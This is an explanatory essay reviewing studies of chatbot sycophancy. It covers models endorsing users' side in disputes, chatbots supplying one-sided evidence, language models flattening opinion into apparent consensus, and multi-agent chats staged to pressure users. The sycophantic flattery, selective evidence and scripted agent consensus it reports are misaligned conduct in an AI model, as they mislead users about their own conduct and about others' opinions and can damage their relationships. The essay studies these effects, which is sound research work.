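Most people have more at stake when they ask a chatbot about a quarrel of their own than when they ask about driverless cars. Suppose Anna's friend served pork at dinner, she told him he ought to be ashamed of himself, and he has stopped answering her messages. She asks a chatbot whether she went too far. If its answer supports her, she may feel less need to apologise.

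### How often chatbots take the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, sent 11,587 messages to 11 language models. Four were commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and seven were models that anyone can download. For each model, they calculated an action endorsement rate:

action endorsement rate = replies that explicitly approve of the user's action ÷ replies that explicitly approve or disapprove of it

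The rate excludes replies that take neither side, which most did. For a typical model, only 885 of the 3,027 replies to general requests for advice were counted. The rate therefore describes which side a model takes when it takes one. In a preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported that the findings also held under a broader definition that counts implicit approval.

On the requests for advice, human advisers endorsed the person's action 39% of the time, and the models did so 48 percentage points more often on average. The human answers came from popular Reddit replies and professional advice columnists. The second set contained 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and other users vote on who was at fault. The researchers kept only posts where users had voted against the writer, and the models sided with the writer in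 51% of them. The third set described potentially harmful actions, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document, and the models endorsed 47% of these.

The paper's best-known figure is that AI affirms users' actions 49% more often than humans do. This seems to be the average of 48, 51 and 47, in which case it is a gap in percentage points rather than a relative increase. On the requests for advice alone, the models endorsed the user more than twice as often as people did.

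The forum's verdicts are a questionable standard for right and wrong. The researchers selected posts that the crowd had condemned, so the human endorsement rate is zero by design and any endorsement by a model counts as excessive. A model that judged each case honestly but more leniently than Reddit users would also score above zero. Voters on the forum may share the outlook of a particular group, and they can read each other's comments, so a thousand votes may represent far fewer independent opinions. Cheng and colleagues got similar results using paid online workers' judgements, so the finding does not depend on Reddit users alone. Even so, the figure measures how far the models depart from common opinion, which may sometimes be wrong.

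### What agreement does to people in a dispute

The same researchers then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes where Reddit users had blamed the person who posted about it but GPT-4o had not. They read a reply that either defended their actions or agreed with the Reddit users, and wrote a message to the other person in the dispute. They then rated how right they thought they had been and how willing they were to make amends, for example by apologising or changing their own behaviour.

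In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot over eight turns. The researchers set up the chatbot to either endorse or disapprove of what the participant had done. The endorsing version took users' side about as often as leading commercial systems do.

The table gives the difference in average ratings, on scales from 1 to 7, between people who received endorsement and people who received disapproval. The percentages are approximate changes relative to the disapproval group.

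| Experiment | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or machine-like reply | +2.04 (62%) | −1.45 (28%) |
| Imagined dispute, with a reply said to be from a human or an AI | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (21%) |
| Own dispute, live chat | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

The live chat is closer to Anna's situation. Compared with the imagined disputes, its effects were about half to two-thirds as large on feeling in the right and a third to a half as large on willingness to make amends. People recalling their own dispute already knew the other person and had formed a view, while those imagining one had only a short description and one reply. A full point on a seven-point scale is still a considerable difference after one short conversation. But the researchers had asked for ambiguous, fairly minor conflicts, and people may hold firmer views about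 serious ones.

Agreement also seemed to affect what people wrote. About 50% of participants apologised or admitted fault in their message to the other person after an endorsing reply, compared with 75% after a disapproving one. This analysis was exploratory, but writing a message is closer to behaviour than rating one's own intentions.

None of the three experiments included people who received a neutral reply or no advice. Cheng and colleagues explain that participants often took neutral replies as approval. The results therefore show that endorsement and disapproval lead people to different judgements, but not how much each contributes to the difference. If Anna had not consulted a chatbot, she might have felt almost as sure of herself as someone the chatbot had defended.

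A warm, human-like tone made no significant difference to either rating, which suggests that the verdict and reasons in the reply mattered more than friendliness. Believing that the reply came from a person rather than an AI also made no significant difference, although participants trusted the supposed human more. The effects were stronger among participants who saw the adviser as objective. This could mean that people give more weight to advice that seems impartial, or that those who accepted the reply were more likely to call it objective afterwards. Participants often described the endorsing chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest".

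The endorsing replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view. If a chatbot tells Anna that she was brave to speak up but leaves out that her friend had cooked for her all afternoon, it is both praising her and withholding something that bears on whether she was wrong.

### Validation and one-sided evidence

An agreeable chatbot can influence people through validation or one-sided evidence. Validation means telling people they are right, reasonable or perceptive. One-sided evidence means giving them considerations, often true, that mostly support what they already think. A chatbot that praised Anna's moral instincts would be validating her, whichever way she leaned. A chatbot that gave her one-sided evidence would tell her about sow crates if she leaned against factory farming, and about cheap protein for poor families if she leaned towards defending it.

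Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. They ran three experiments with 3,285 people on gun control, abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. These are political questions, but people's answers often rest on moral views.

*Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that 1,083 people in the first experiment had a short conversation with GPT-4o. One group discussed gun control with a chatbot instructed to affirm their view, and another with a chatbot instructed to question it. A third group discussed gun control with the model as it normally behaves, and a control group talked about owning cats and dogs. The second experiment used a similar design with GPT-5 and the other three topics.

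According to Iyer, the affirming chatbot raised the extremity of people's attitudes by 2.68 percentage points and their certainty by 4.04. The challenging chatbot lowered extremity by 2.28 points and also made people less certain. GPT-4o without special instructions did not significantly increase extremity.

The third experiment involved 1,183 people and models from three companies. The chatbots affirmed or challenged the participant, either with facts or without. When the chatbots gave facts, people ended up with more extreme attitudes after affirmation than after challenge, but without facts there was no difference. Affirmation mainly affected how much people enjoyed the conversation.

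Part of what people call flattery therefore seems to work through reasons. If a true fact about gun deaths makes someone surer that gun laws should be stricter, she could be responding to a reason even though the chatbot chose the fact to please her. But the experiment only compared replies that contained facts with replies that didn't, and did not test whether bad facts would have worked as well as good ones. Some participants may simply have been impressed that the reply contained evidence.

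People also had trouble noticing the selection when it supported their views. They considered the affirming chatbots unbiased and the challenging ones highly biased. Someone who already favours gun control may see a list of arguments for it as a fair account of the subject.

### How selected examples mislead a careful thinker

Selected evidence can mislead even people who reason well. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) consider a perfect Bayesian learner, who revises her beliefs exactly as probability theory requires.

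The user has seen some initial evidence, d₀, and gives each hypothesis h a probability, p(h | d₀). She then mentions one hypothesis to a chatbot, and is more likely to mention one she thinks is probable. An unbiased chatbot would respond with an example drawn from the world, but a sycophantic one responds with an example, d₁, of the kind she would expect if that hypothesis were true. She assumes the example came from the world and revises her beliefs accordingly.

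To revise her belief in h, she multiplies its old probability by the chance of seeing d₁ if h is true, and divides by the overall chance she gives to seeing d₁. The derivation then averages her new belief over all the hypotheses she might have mentioned and all the examples she might have received. Because she chose the hypothesis according to her own beliefs and the chatbot chose the example to fit it, each example turns up exactly as often as she expected. The overall chance of seeing d₁ therefore cancels out, leaving:

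average of p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(h | d₀)

The average belief in a large group of such learners would be the same after the conversation as before it. The calculation does not include the true state of the world, so the truth cannot move the learners towards the right answer.

Individual learners do change, however. Suppose Anna thinks that either 80% or 20% of pig farms use crates, and that both are equally likely. She tells the chatbot that she suspects the higher figure, and it describes farms to her as if that figure were correct. Each farm with crates multiplies her odds for the higher figure by four (0.8 ÷ 0.2), and each farm without them divides her odds by four. After ten farms, typically eight with crates and two without, her odds are 4⁶, or about 4,000 to one.

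If Anna had mentioned the lower figure, she would have become just as sure of that. Among many people in her position, half would mention each figure. Nearly all of them would become almost certain of their own guess, but the average probability they gave the higher figure would stay at one half. Every farm the chatbot described could be real, and Anna's only mistake would be to treat the farms as a fair sample. If she knew that the chatbot had chosen them to fit her guess, they would no longer affect her belief about how common crates are.

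Batista and Griffiths tested this prediction by giving 557 participants a number puzzle. Each participant saw the sequence 2-4-6, guessed the rule behind it and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. An AI based on GPT-5.1 then gave them two more sequences, and they guessed and rated their confidence again after each one. The rule was that all three numbers had to be even, but people tend to guess something narrower, such as numbers rising by two. The sequence 8-10-12 fits both rules, so it can make a wrong guess look right.

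| How the AI chose its sequences | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from sequences of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To confirm the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

The default model produced results close to those of the model instructed to confirm people's guesses. People who saw random sequences found the rule five times as often as those who used the default model, although about 70% still missed it. Their large drop in confidence was appropriate, because most of their first guesses were wrong. More of them failed to give a final confidence rating than in the confirming group (16.1% against 1.8%), but this is unlikely to explain such a large gap between the groups.

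In a fifth group, the AI had instructions to validate participants enthusiastically, but the instructions did not specify which sequences to show. In this group, 11.8% of participants found the rule, so extra praise did not seem to worsen the default model's effect. A confirming example could keep people believing a wrong rule even without praise.

The puzzle took about five minutes, and nobody had strong feelings about the answer. It also had a correct answer, whereas people disagree about what would settle a moral question. But many moral judgements depend partly on examples. If Anna suspects that her friend is selfish and asks a chatbot to help her make sense of his behaviour, it may help her think of five selfish things he has done and none of the generous ones.

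### Advice that moved people the other way

People do not always become more extreme after talking to an agreeable chatbot. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, the economists John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann report an experiment in which a sycophantic chatbot moved people away from their initial leanings.

They recruited 1,510 Americans and used 30 decision tasks from earlier research, so they could not pick tasks likely to produce a particular result. Eight of the tasks involved moral or social concerns. In one, participants decided how much of three dollars to send to a stranger, knowing the amount would be doubled but might get lost on the way. In another, they decided how much of a competition winner's prize to give to the loser, when the winner might have won on merit or by a coin toss.

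In each of ten tasks, participants first said which way they were leaning. They then either decided straight away or talked to a chatbot for up to four minutes before deciding. One version of the chatbot had instructions meant to make it behave like ordinary consumer chatbots. The other had an added instruction to help people feel confident in their leaning and their reasons for it.

The ordinary version was sycophantic. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning. With the added instruction, the share rose to 77%.

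Conlon and Schwardmann measured polarisation as the gap between the average choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions. Without a chat, the gap was about one standard deviation. The ordinary chatbot reduced it by about a fifth (0.22 standard deviations), and people on both sides moved towards the middle. The more sycophantic version left the gap roughly unchanged. The ordinary chatbot's effect cannot simply be the usual drift of extreme answers towards the middle, because people who had no chat would have drifted too.

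The ordinary chatbot's effect did not differ significantly between moral and non-moral tasks. Choices moved closer together in ten tasks, at least by a lenient statistical standard, and further apart in only one, which was about buying coffee. To avoid a problem with measuring movement on a two-point scale, Conlon and Schwardmann replaced the choices in three yes-or-no tasks with ratings of certainty. The overall reduction was then 0.13 standard deviations.

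The result surprised other researchers. Of 249 experts in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, 82% had predicted that the chatbot would push people further apart.

A likely explanation is that even sycophantic replies contained things people had overlooked. If 62% of the considerations support someone's leaning, the other 38% oppose it, and the person has probably thought less about those. In one conversation, a participant was inclined to sign up for more paid counting jobs. The chatbot agreed that this could increase earnings, but warned that repetitive work can feel longer than expected. After talking to the ordinary chatbot, people also made smaller errors on tasks with a correct answer, which suggests that they had learned something.

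This fits Rathje and colleagues' findings about facts and validation. Across the tasks and chatbot versions, the share of supporting considerations predicted changes in people's choices better than agreement or flattery did, and flattery was the weakest predictor. Someone who hears two good arguments for her view and one against it that she had never considered may reasonably become less extreme, even if the chatbot also compliments her.

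### What could reconcile the findings

The experiments' results differ less when the same kind of comparison is made in each. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people ended up closer to their initial leanings with the more sycophantic of their two chatbots than with the other. Rathje and colleagues found a similar difference between affirming and challenging chatbots, as did Cheng and colleagues between endorsement and disapproval.

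Cheng and colleagues had no group that could show whether people end up worse off than if they had not asked the chatbot. Rathje and colleagues' control group talked about pets, and compared with them, people who used GPT-4o without special instructions did not become significantly more extreme about gun control. Conlon and Schwardmann found that an ordinary chatbot made people less extreme. These studies therefore provide little evidence that default models increase extremity, although models instructed to affirm people's views can do so.

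A personal stake could change this. Nobody needs to protect their reputation when deciding how much of three dollars to send to a stranger, but Anna may badly want to hear that she treated her friend fairly. The chatbot also has all the rules of the money game but only Anna's side of the quarrel. Her account may leave out that her friend had already agreed to cook vegetarian food next time. Conlon and Schwardmann expect sycophancy to have stronger effects where people's identity or self-image is involved.

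The studies also measured different things. Feeling in the right about a past quarrel is a moral judgement about oneself, while sending money to a stranger is a choice that may reflect generosity, calculation or both. People can also become more confident in a judgement without changing it. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants were surer of their final choices after using the ordinary chatbot, even though those choices had moved away from their initial leanings on average.

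A small study of moral dilemmas showed this pattern more clearly. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling Right vs. Being Right*, asked 31 people to discuss three dilemmas with GPT-4o, including whether to tell a friend that her fiancé had been unfaithful. In one conversation, the chatbot praised the participant's choice and disparaged the alternative. In another, it avoided disagreeing and stressed that the decision was the participant's alone. In a third, it discussed both sides.

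People changed their choice in only 3.2% of the conversations. Their confidence rose by 9.0 points out of 100 after praise and 8.4 when the chatbot only avoided disagreement, compared with 4.7 after the balanced discussion. The agreeable styles also left people less open to other views. These figures are uncertain because there were so few participants, but they suggest that a chatbot may make people surer of a moral choice by leaving their reasons unchallenged, even if it doesn't flatter them.

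People's stated preferences also depend on the alternatives. Cheng and colleagues' participants rated approving replies higher in quality than disapproving ones and were more willing to return to the chatbot that gave them. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants compared a fairly sycophantic chatbot with a very sycophantic one and found the very sycophantic one slightly less useful and enjoyable. People may like agreement up to a point, and current models may already be near that point.

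### How long the effects last

These experiments measured people's views during or soon after the conversation, so they provide little evidence about how long any change lasts. Teng and colleagues and Lyu and colleagues both found effects two weeks later, but their chatbots argued for a position, often against the participant's own. The effects of agreement might fade faster because it gives people less to remember, or last longer because it doesn't conflict with their existing views.

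Conlon and Schwardmann's participants had six or seven chats in about an hour, and the effect on their choices was no different in the second half of the session. People who used AI tools at least weekly moved further from their initial leanings than less frequent users did, so there is no sign that regular use makes people more susceptible to having their leanings reinforced, though frequent users may also differ in many other ways. In Batista and Griffiths's model, by contrast, each additional example that fits a person's guess makes her more certain, so the harm should grow the longer she discusses the same belief.

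*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time* (Ibrahim et al., 2026) examined a slower effect, on how people experience one another's company. Most participants who could choose between styles of AI preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel most understood, not because its advice was better. If Anna came to find her friend tiring by comparison, she might put off calling him even after she had stopped believing she was right.

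## Do people hear a chatbot's answer as the voice of general opinion?

If a chatbot tells Anna that she was too hard on her friend, she may take this as one opinion or as a sign of what people in general would think of her. In the second case, the reply would work as social proof even though it mentions nobody else. How she takes it depends on what she believes about chatbots. She would be right to hear general opinion in the reply only to the extent that a chatbot's answers match what people think.

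### How a language model resembles a crowd

A language model learns from text by an enormous number of people. If most people who write about robbing a neighbour call it wrong, the model learns that "wrong" is a likely word when the subject comes up. The researchers Jim Waldo and Soline Boussard therefore compare language models to crowdsourcing, which means putting a question to a large crowd instead of an expert. In their example, quoted in The Decoder's *LLMs are 'consensus machines' similar to crowdsourcing, Harvard study finds*, a model completes "grass is" with "green" because people usually write that word next, regardless of the grass's actual colour.

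Waldo and Boussard asked several models questions that varied in how obscure and controversial they were. The models usually got widely known things right, such as famous quotations from Barack Obama. They did worse on specialised subjects, and sometimes credited real groups of co-authors with papers they had not written. The models are several generations old, but newer ones are still trained on human text.

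Models do not work as opinion polls, because the people who wrote their training text are not a fair sample of the population, later training changes their answers, and they do not give each opinion in proportion to how many people hold it.

The people who wrote a chatbot's training text are not a fair sample of the public, because some people write a great deal online and others almost nothing, and some opinions spread further than others. Text also records what people were willing to say, which may differ from what they think. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) explores this problem using simulated groups whose members were played by language models, with 80% of each group privately opposed to a policy. After a discussion in which many dissenters went along with the policy, the researchers asked the dissenters what share of the group privately opposed it. The average estimate was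 66% for GPT-4o-mini and 49% for GPT-4o. A third model's figures are hard to interpret, because its average estimate was 42% but almost none of its individual estimates were below 50%. The models were only playing roles, but the results suggest that they can rely too much on public statements when judging private opinion.

Developers then change the model's answers through further training. They reward replies that human raters prefer and often add guardrails that steer the model away from certain answers on controversial subjects. Both steps depend on the judgement of the company and the people it hires.

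### How a small majority can look unanimous

Suppose opinion on a moral question splits 60 to 40. A model that gave each answer as often as people hold it would agree with a randomly chosen person 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). A model that always gave the majority answer would agree 60% of the time. Li, Li and Qiu (2025), in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, prove that always giving the most common answer maximises the chance of agreeing with a randomly chosen person, however many answers are possible. They suggest that training pushes models towards this strategy.

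Their explanation fits the later stages of training better than it fits pre-training, the first stage. The standard scoring rule in pre-training penalises a model heavily for giving a low probability to something a person wrote. A model scores best under that rule by matching the proportions in the text, so a 60 to 40 split in the text should stay 60 to 40 in the model's predictions.

Preference training can turn the same split into near-unanimity in a model's answers, even if no rater is biased. If every rater prefers the reply he or she agrees with, the majority reply wins 60% of comparisons, which corresponds to a gap of about 0.4 between the two replies' scores. In an idealised calculation with a penalty strength of 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the majority reply by about 58, so the model would give that reply about 99% of the time. Real training is messier than this calculation.

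In a milder case, the model gives the majority answer 95% of the time. If Anna read its answers as a poll, she would conclude that 95% of people agreed, when the true figure is 60%. Comparing notes with friends who had asked the same question wouldn't correct her estimate, because nearly all of them would have received the same answer. The model might also give the majority answer 95% of the time when opinion splits 90 to 10, so its answers could show which side is larger but not by how much. In any case, most users ask once, and a single answer can't show a split.

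### Comparisons with real people

In *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025) asked 2,046 people and 35 models whether they agreed with statements such as "eighty percent of success is showing up", and whether they thought most other people would agree. Each person rated 50 of the 4,407 statements, and each model rated all of them. A model scored well if it agreed with the human majority and also predicted the majority correctly. The average score was 71.9%, and 25 of the 35 models did worse than the median person.

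The researchers then treated each model as a whole population. If a model gave "yes" a probability of 90%, they counted this as 90% of imaginary people saying yes. They used these figures to score how close each statement was to common sense, and compared the scores with those from real people. The best model's correlation was 0.43 and GPT-4o's was 0.13, compared with 0.60 between two random halves of the human sample. Many models' scores bunched near 0% or 100%, partly because the models were extremely confident in their answers. Nguyen and colleagues think training after the first stage is the likely cause.

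The comparison may understate what models have learned about public opinion, because a model's probability for a word isn't meant to measure the share of people who hold a view. But users receive answers drawn from these probabilities, so the bunching affects what they see.

Li and colleagues studied two moral and political questions, abortion and the treatment of unauthorised immigrants. They took 395 combinations of sex, race, education and religion from a large 2020 American election survey and had GPT-4 and three versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 answer as a person of each description. The table gives the share of these groups in which one answer accounted for more than 95% of responses.

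| Source of the answers | Abortion | Immigration |
|---|---|---|
| Survey respondents | 40% | 30% |
| GPT-4 | 80% | nearly all |
| Llama 3.1, largest version | 80% | nearly all |

The smallest Llama model's answers on abortion varied about as much as the survey respondents' did, but it was the least accurate of the four. The survey figures probably make real groups look more united than they are, because the average group had only about 16 members (6,475 respondents in 395 groups), and in very small groups everyone may agree by chance. The models may therefore exaggerate agreement even more than the table suggests.

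GPT-4 also gave inconsistent answers about which view was the most common. With no description of the respondent, it favoured leaving the decision on abortion entirely to the woman, the option that half of the survey respondents had chosen. When the researchers specified all four characteristics and combined the groups in their real proportions, the leading answer was that the law should permit abortion only in cases of rape, incest or danger to the woman's life, which only 23% of respondents had chosen.

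Neither study examined ordinary conversations. Chatbots often answer contested moral questions by describing several positions, which doesn't make opinion sound unanimous. The loss of variety matters more when a user asks for a plain verdict or the chatbot has instructions to give one.

### When a chatbot says "most people"

A chatbot can also make direct claims about public opinion, for example by telling Anna that most people now accept that factory farming is cruel. Norm messages like this have shifted moral ratings in some experiments. "Most people" gives a descriptive norm, and "now" suggests a trend. The claim can influence Anna even if she doesn't regard the chatbot as a crowd, because she only has to believe it, as she might believe a newspaper's report of a poll.

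It is unclear how often chatbots make unprompted claims about what people think. Researchers could find out by asking the main chatbots several hundred moral questions and counting these claims. They could then check the claims against surveys.

Nguyen and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how accurate the claims might be. For most models, the two parts of the score were about equal, so the average model predicted the majority's side correctly perhaps seven times in ten, compared with five in ten for guessing. But the statements were mostly about everyday life, and models may do better or worse on moral questions. Even a correct claim about "most people" can mislead, because the phrase could mean 51% or 99%.

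The models also gave the same answer to both questions about 90% of the time, so when a chatbot says that most people accept something, it may be restating its own verdict. People similarly tend to overestimate how many others share their opinions, which psychologists call the false consensus effect.

A claim that a view is spreading also needs figures from at least two dates. The version of GPT-4 that Li and colleagues tested was trained on text up to December 2023. A chatbot that searches the web can find a newer poll, but one that relies only on its training could present an old trend as current. Anna could guard against this by asking which survey the claim came from and when the survey took place.

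### Neutral, but on whose behalf?

There is fair evidence that users see chatbots as neutral. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, some participants described the chatbot as objective in their comments. The comments may understate how common this impression was, since others could have shared it without writing it down. Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* reports that people are more open to opposing policy positions when they are told the message comes from an AI. Zakary Tormala, one of the researchers, had expected this because people believe that AI does not intend to persuade, is not inherently biased and can draw on a wealth of information.

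DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested how much this impression matters by weakening it. Each of the 2,144 American participants held an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. They each had a three-round conversation with a version of ChatGPT that argued for the economists' view. Before the conversation, some read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed, and saw a photograph of OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

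The conversation lowered agreement with the mistaken belief by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 when participants saw no warning, and by 0.86 points, or 28% less, when they did. Participants who read the warning also wrote more and argued back more. Perceived neutrality therefore seems to make a chatbot more persuasive, although most of the effect remained with the warning.

People can see a speaker as neutral without taking her to represent the public. They expect a judge to be neutral, for example, but they don't treat her ruling as an opinion poll. And a partisan speaker may express what millions of people think.

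Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* that chatbots which speak in a single authoritative voice help to manufacture consensus. They propose interfaces that show several personas with different views side by side. The evidence they review on manufactured consensus is mainly about political bias, sycophancy and persuasion. It shows how chatbots may change what users think, but not what users infer about other people's opinions.

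### Expert, reference tool or crowd

User surveys fit better with the idea that people treat chatbots as experts or reference tools. In *Close encounters of the AI kind*, Rainie (2025) reports that 49% of Americans who use language models think the models are smarter than they themselves are. In a Pew Research Center survey, searching for information was the most common use of chatbots, mentioned by 42% of users (The Next Web, 2026).

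*How do people think AI works?* (Mishra, 2026) describes a survey that asked what an AI does when it answers a question. Of the respondents, 45% thought it looks up the exact answer in a database, and 21% thought it follows a prewritten script. Only 28% chose the correct answer, that it guesses the next words from patterns it has learned. The options Mishra lists don't include summarising what people think, so the survey can't show how many would have chosen that.

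People may not have a settled idea of where a chatbot's answer comes from. In interviews described in CNTI's *Where Information Comes From*, many people lacked words for how chatbots produce answers and used words such as "thinking" and "reading" instead. This wording suggests that they picture one mind at work, though it may only be a convenient way of speaking.

Seeing a chatbot as an expert also doesn't guarantee that people will value its advice. In *Me vs. the machine?*, participants rated the same advice as less effective and lower in quality when they believed ChatGPT, rather than another online worker, had written it. Researchers writing for Tech Policy Press found little evidence that ChatGPT's persuasiveness in their study came from its identity as an AI. If replies persuade mainly through their content, it may matter little whether users picture the source as a crowd, an expert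 or a database.

The pictures can also overlap. If Anna thinks a chatbot looks up answers in a database, she may assume that its answer about her quarrel with her friend draws on what other people have said about similar quarrels. She would then be close to hearing the answer as general opinion.

Still, the three ways of understanding a chatbot lead to different predictions about how Anna would respond to a plain verdict.

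| How Anna sees the chatbot | Her estimate of how many people agree with the verdict | What should weaken the verdict's influence on her |
|---|---|---|
| As a voice of general opinion | Rises, even if the reply mentions nobody else | A reliable poll showing that most people disagree |
| As an expert | Changes little | Evidence that it judges such cases badly |
| As a reference tool | Changes little unless the reply gives a figure | Learning that no source supports the reply |

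### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to measure people's estimates of public opinion before and after they talk to an ordinary chatbot. The closest is by Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*. They asked 248 Democrats and 252 Republicans to estimate how a typical member of the other party would answer six questions about environmentally friendly consumption. Participants then talked for ten minutes with GPT-4o, instructed to answer as such a person, and estimated again.

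Their estimates became more accurate by 0.39 points on a five-point scale, even though the chatbot was more extreme than the people it represented. Real Republicans averaged 3.73 on the questions, for example, while the chatbot playing a Republican scored 3.08. Democrats' initial estimates of Republican opinion were so far off that the chatbot's exaggerated version was still closer to the truth.

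The experiment suggests that people can get their idea of a group's opinions from a chatbot, even one that misrepresents the group. But the researchers had told participants to find out how the other party thinks and had set the chatbot up as that party's representative, whereas Anna's chatbot doesn't represent any group. The study also had no comparison group that made both estimates without the conversation, so answering the questions a second time could account for part of the change.

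Other studies measured related effects but did not test whether people take an AI's answer as general opinion. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), 2,004 people viewed mock search pages, and those who saw an AI summary reported attitudes closer to its position. They may have read it as a summary of views on the web, but the reported results cover their own attitudes, intentions and support for policies. *Tailored to you* (2026) found that people became more accepting of seeking advice, care and friendship from chatbots during a study in which they used one. This was also a change in their own views, not in what they thought others accepted.

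To test this directly, researchers could ask participants whether factory farming is wrong and what percentage of adults in their country would say so, paying a bonus for estimates close to the result of a real survey. They would then randomly assign each participant to read one of four texts: a chatbot's verdict with reasons, the same words under the name of an individual writer, the chatbot's verdict with an added claim that most people agree, or a chatbot's reply on an unrelated subject. Everyone would then answer both questions again. To have a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.15 standard deviations between two groups, the researchers would need about 700 people in each.

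The comparison with an individual writer controls for the false consensus effect. Someone persuaded by the reasons may raise her estimate of how many people agree simply because she now agrees herself, whoever the author was. If the chatbot's verdict raised estimates more than the writer's did, even though both changed participants' own views equally, users would probably be treating the chatbot's answer as partly an expression of general opinion. If the two verdicts had the same effect and only the claim about most people raised estimates further, users would be treating the chatbot as a single voice that can report general opinion.

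## Does agreement among several AI systems act like a human majority?

A group of AI agents can show Anna a majority, while a single chatbot can only tell her what most people think. An agent here is a chatbot with its own name and role in a conversation. Suppose Anna joins a group chat with three agents and asks whether she should apologise to her friend. All three could say yes. Two could take her side while the third disagrees, or those two could then switch to the third's view, one after the other. If the agents were people, Anna could learn something from each of these patterns about how her behaviour looks to others.

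Agreement among AI agents may not give a user the evidence that agreement among people would, because one language model can write all the agents' messages. Whoever runs the chat can use system prompts to set how many agents oppose the user and when one of them changes sides.

### The same arguments from more voices

Song, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, tested whether the number of agents matters when the arguments stay the same. In the study, 94 people talked with one, three or five agents about whether to allow self-driving cars on the roads and whether violent video games make young people violent. The agents agreed with each participant on one question and disagreed on the other. The researchers wrote the arguments in advance, and a lone agent presented all the arguments that groups of three or five divided among themselves. Participants knew the agents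 were AI.

People who faced three agents that disagreed with them moved an average of 0.51 points towards the agents' view on a six-point scale, while people who faced one such agent moved 0.16 points away from its view. The gap is fairly large given that nobody heard an extra argument, but it is uncertain because each group had only about 30 people.

Five agents did not shift people's views more than three did. Twelve people in the five-agent group moved away from the agents' view, compared with seven of the 33 in the three-agent group. (The paper gives the twelve as 30% of a group of 30, so one of its figures must be wrong.) Song and colleagues suggest that these people were showing what psychologists call reactance, pushing back against a threat to their freedom to disagree. Some wrote that they felt "ganged up on", and one compared the chat to "mean girls but with AI".

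Of the people with one agent, 3% said they had felt pressure to agree, compared with 12% of those with three and 20% of those with five. Participants' ratings of how much pressure they felt also rose with the number of agents, but their ratings of how much the agents' opinions had informed their own did not. This looks more like wanting to fit in than treating the agents' opinions as evidence. But the five-agent group was about seven years younger on average than the other groups, and younger people in it tended to report more pressure, so age may explain part of the difference.

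The results also varied by question. Three agents shifted people's opinions more than one did on whether video games make people violent, but not on self-driving cars. Research could in principle settle the first question, whereas the second depends partly on values. Two questions are too few to establish a pattern, but a larger experiment found a similar split.

### A majority, a dissenter and a conversion

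For that experiment, reported in *Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives*, Lee and Lee (2026) put 127 people in the UK and the US into group chats with three agents based on GPT-4o. Each participant judged one factual statement, such as that koalas belong to the bear family, and one statement about values or preferences, such as that customers must always leave a tip at restaurants. They marked their opinion on a scale from −50 to +50 before the chat and after each of its four rounds.

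For some participants, all three agents opposed their view throughout. For others, one opposed it and two supported it. A third set of chats began with the same split, but the researchers' software replaced the supporters' instructions, so one switched sides in the third round and the other in the fourth.

The table shows how far people moved from their starting opinion in either direction, and their net shift towards the opposing view. A negative net shift means that, on average, people became firmer in their starting opinion. The figures are averages over the four rounds, calculated from the coefficients of Lee and Lee's statistical models.

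| What the agents did | Facts: distance moved | Facts: net shift | Values: distance moved | Values: net shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three opposed the participant | 31 | 12 | 11 | 4 |
| One opposed, two supported | 24 | 13 | 11 | −2 |
| One opposed, then the others joined it | 18 | 3 | 11 | −5 |

On factual statements, people moved furthest when all three agents opposed them. The difference from the staged conversion was statistically significant in every round, and the difference from the lone dissenter was significant in the last two. But much of this movement was away from the majority's position. On net, the majority moved people toward its position no more than the lone dissenter did, and the net shifts did not differ reliably between the groups. United opposition seems to have made people reconsider without making them much more likely to agree.

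On value statements, people's opinions shifted by about the same small amount whatever the agents did. The net shift towards the opposing view was largest when the agents were united in opposition, as conformity would predict, but the differences between groups were not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. With just over 40 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Lee and Lee had also chosen topics on which people were unlikely to hold extreme opinions. Moderate opinions may be easier to change, but people may also see little need to agree with others about a topic such as tipping.

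The staged conversion moved people least on factual statements, partly because they faced united opposition only in the last round. Even then, they had moved much less than people who had faced it from the start. Some still thought the switches were meaningful. "When others started joining the minority, I felt I must have missed something," one wrote. People may draw the same conclusion from news of a trend, but here it was mistaken because the agents switched on schedule. By the end, people who had watched the conversion had also gained more confidence in their factual answers than those who had heard a lone dissenter.

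### When agreement looks staged

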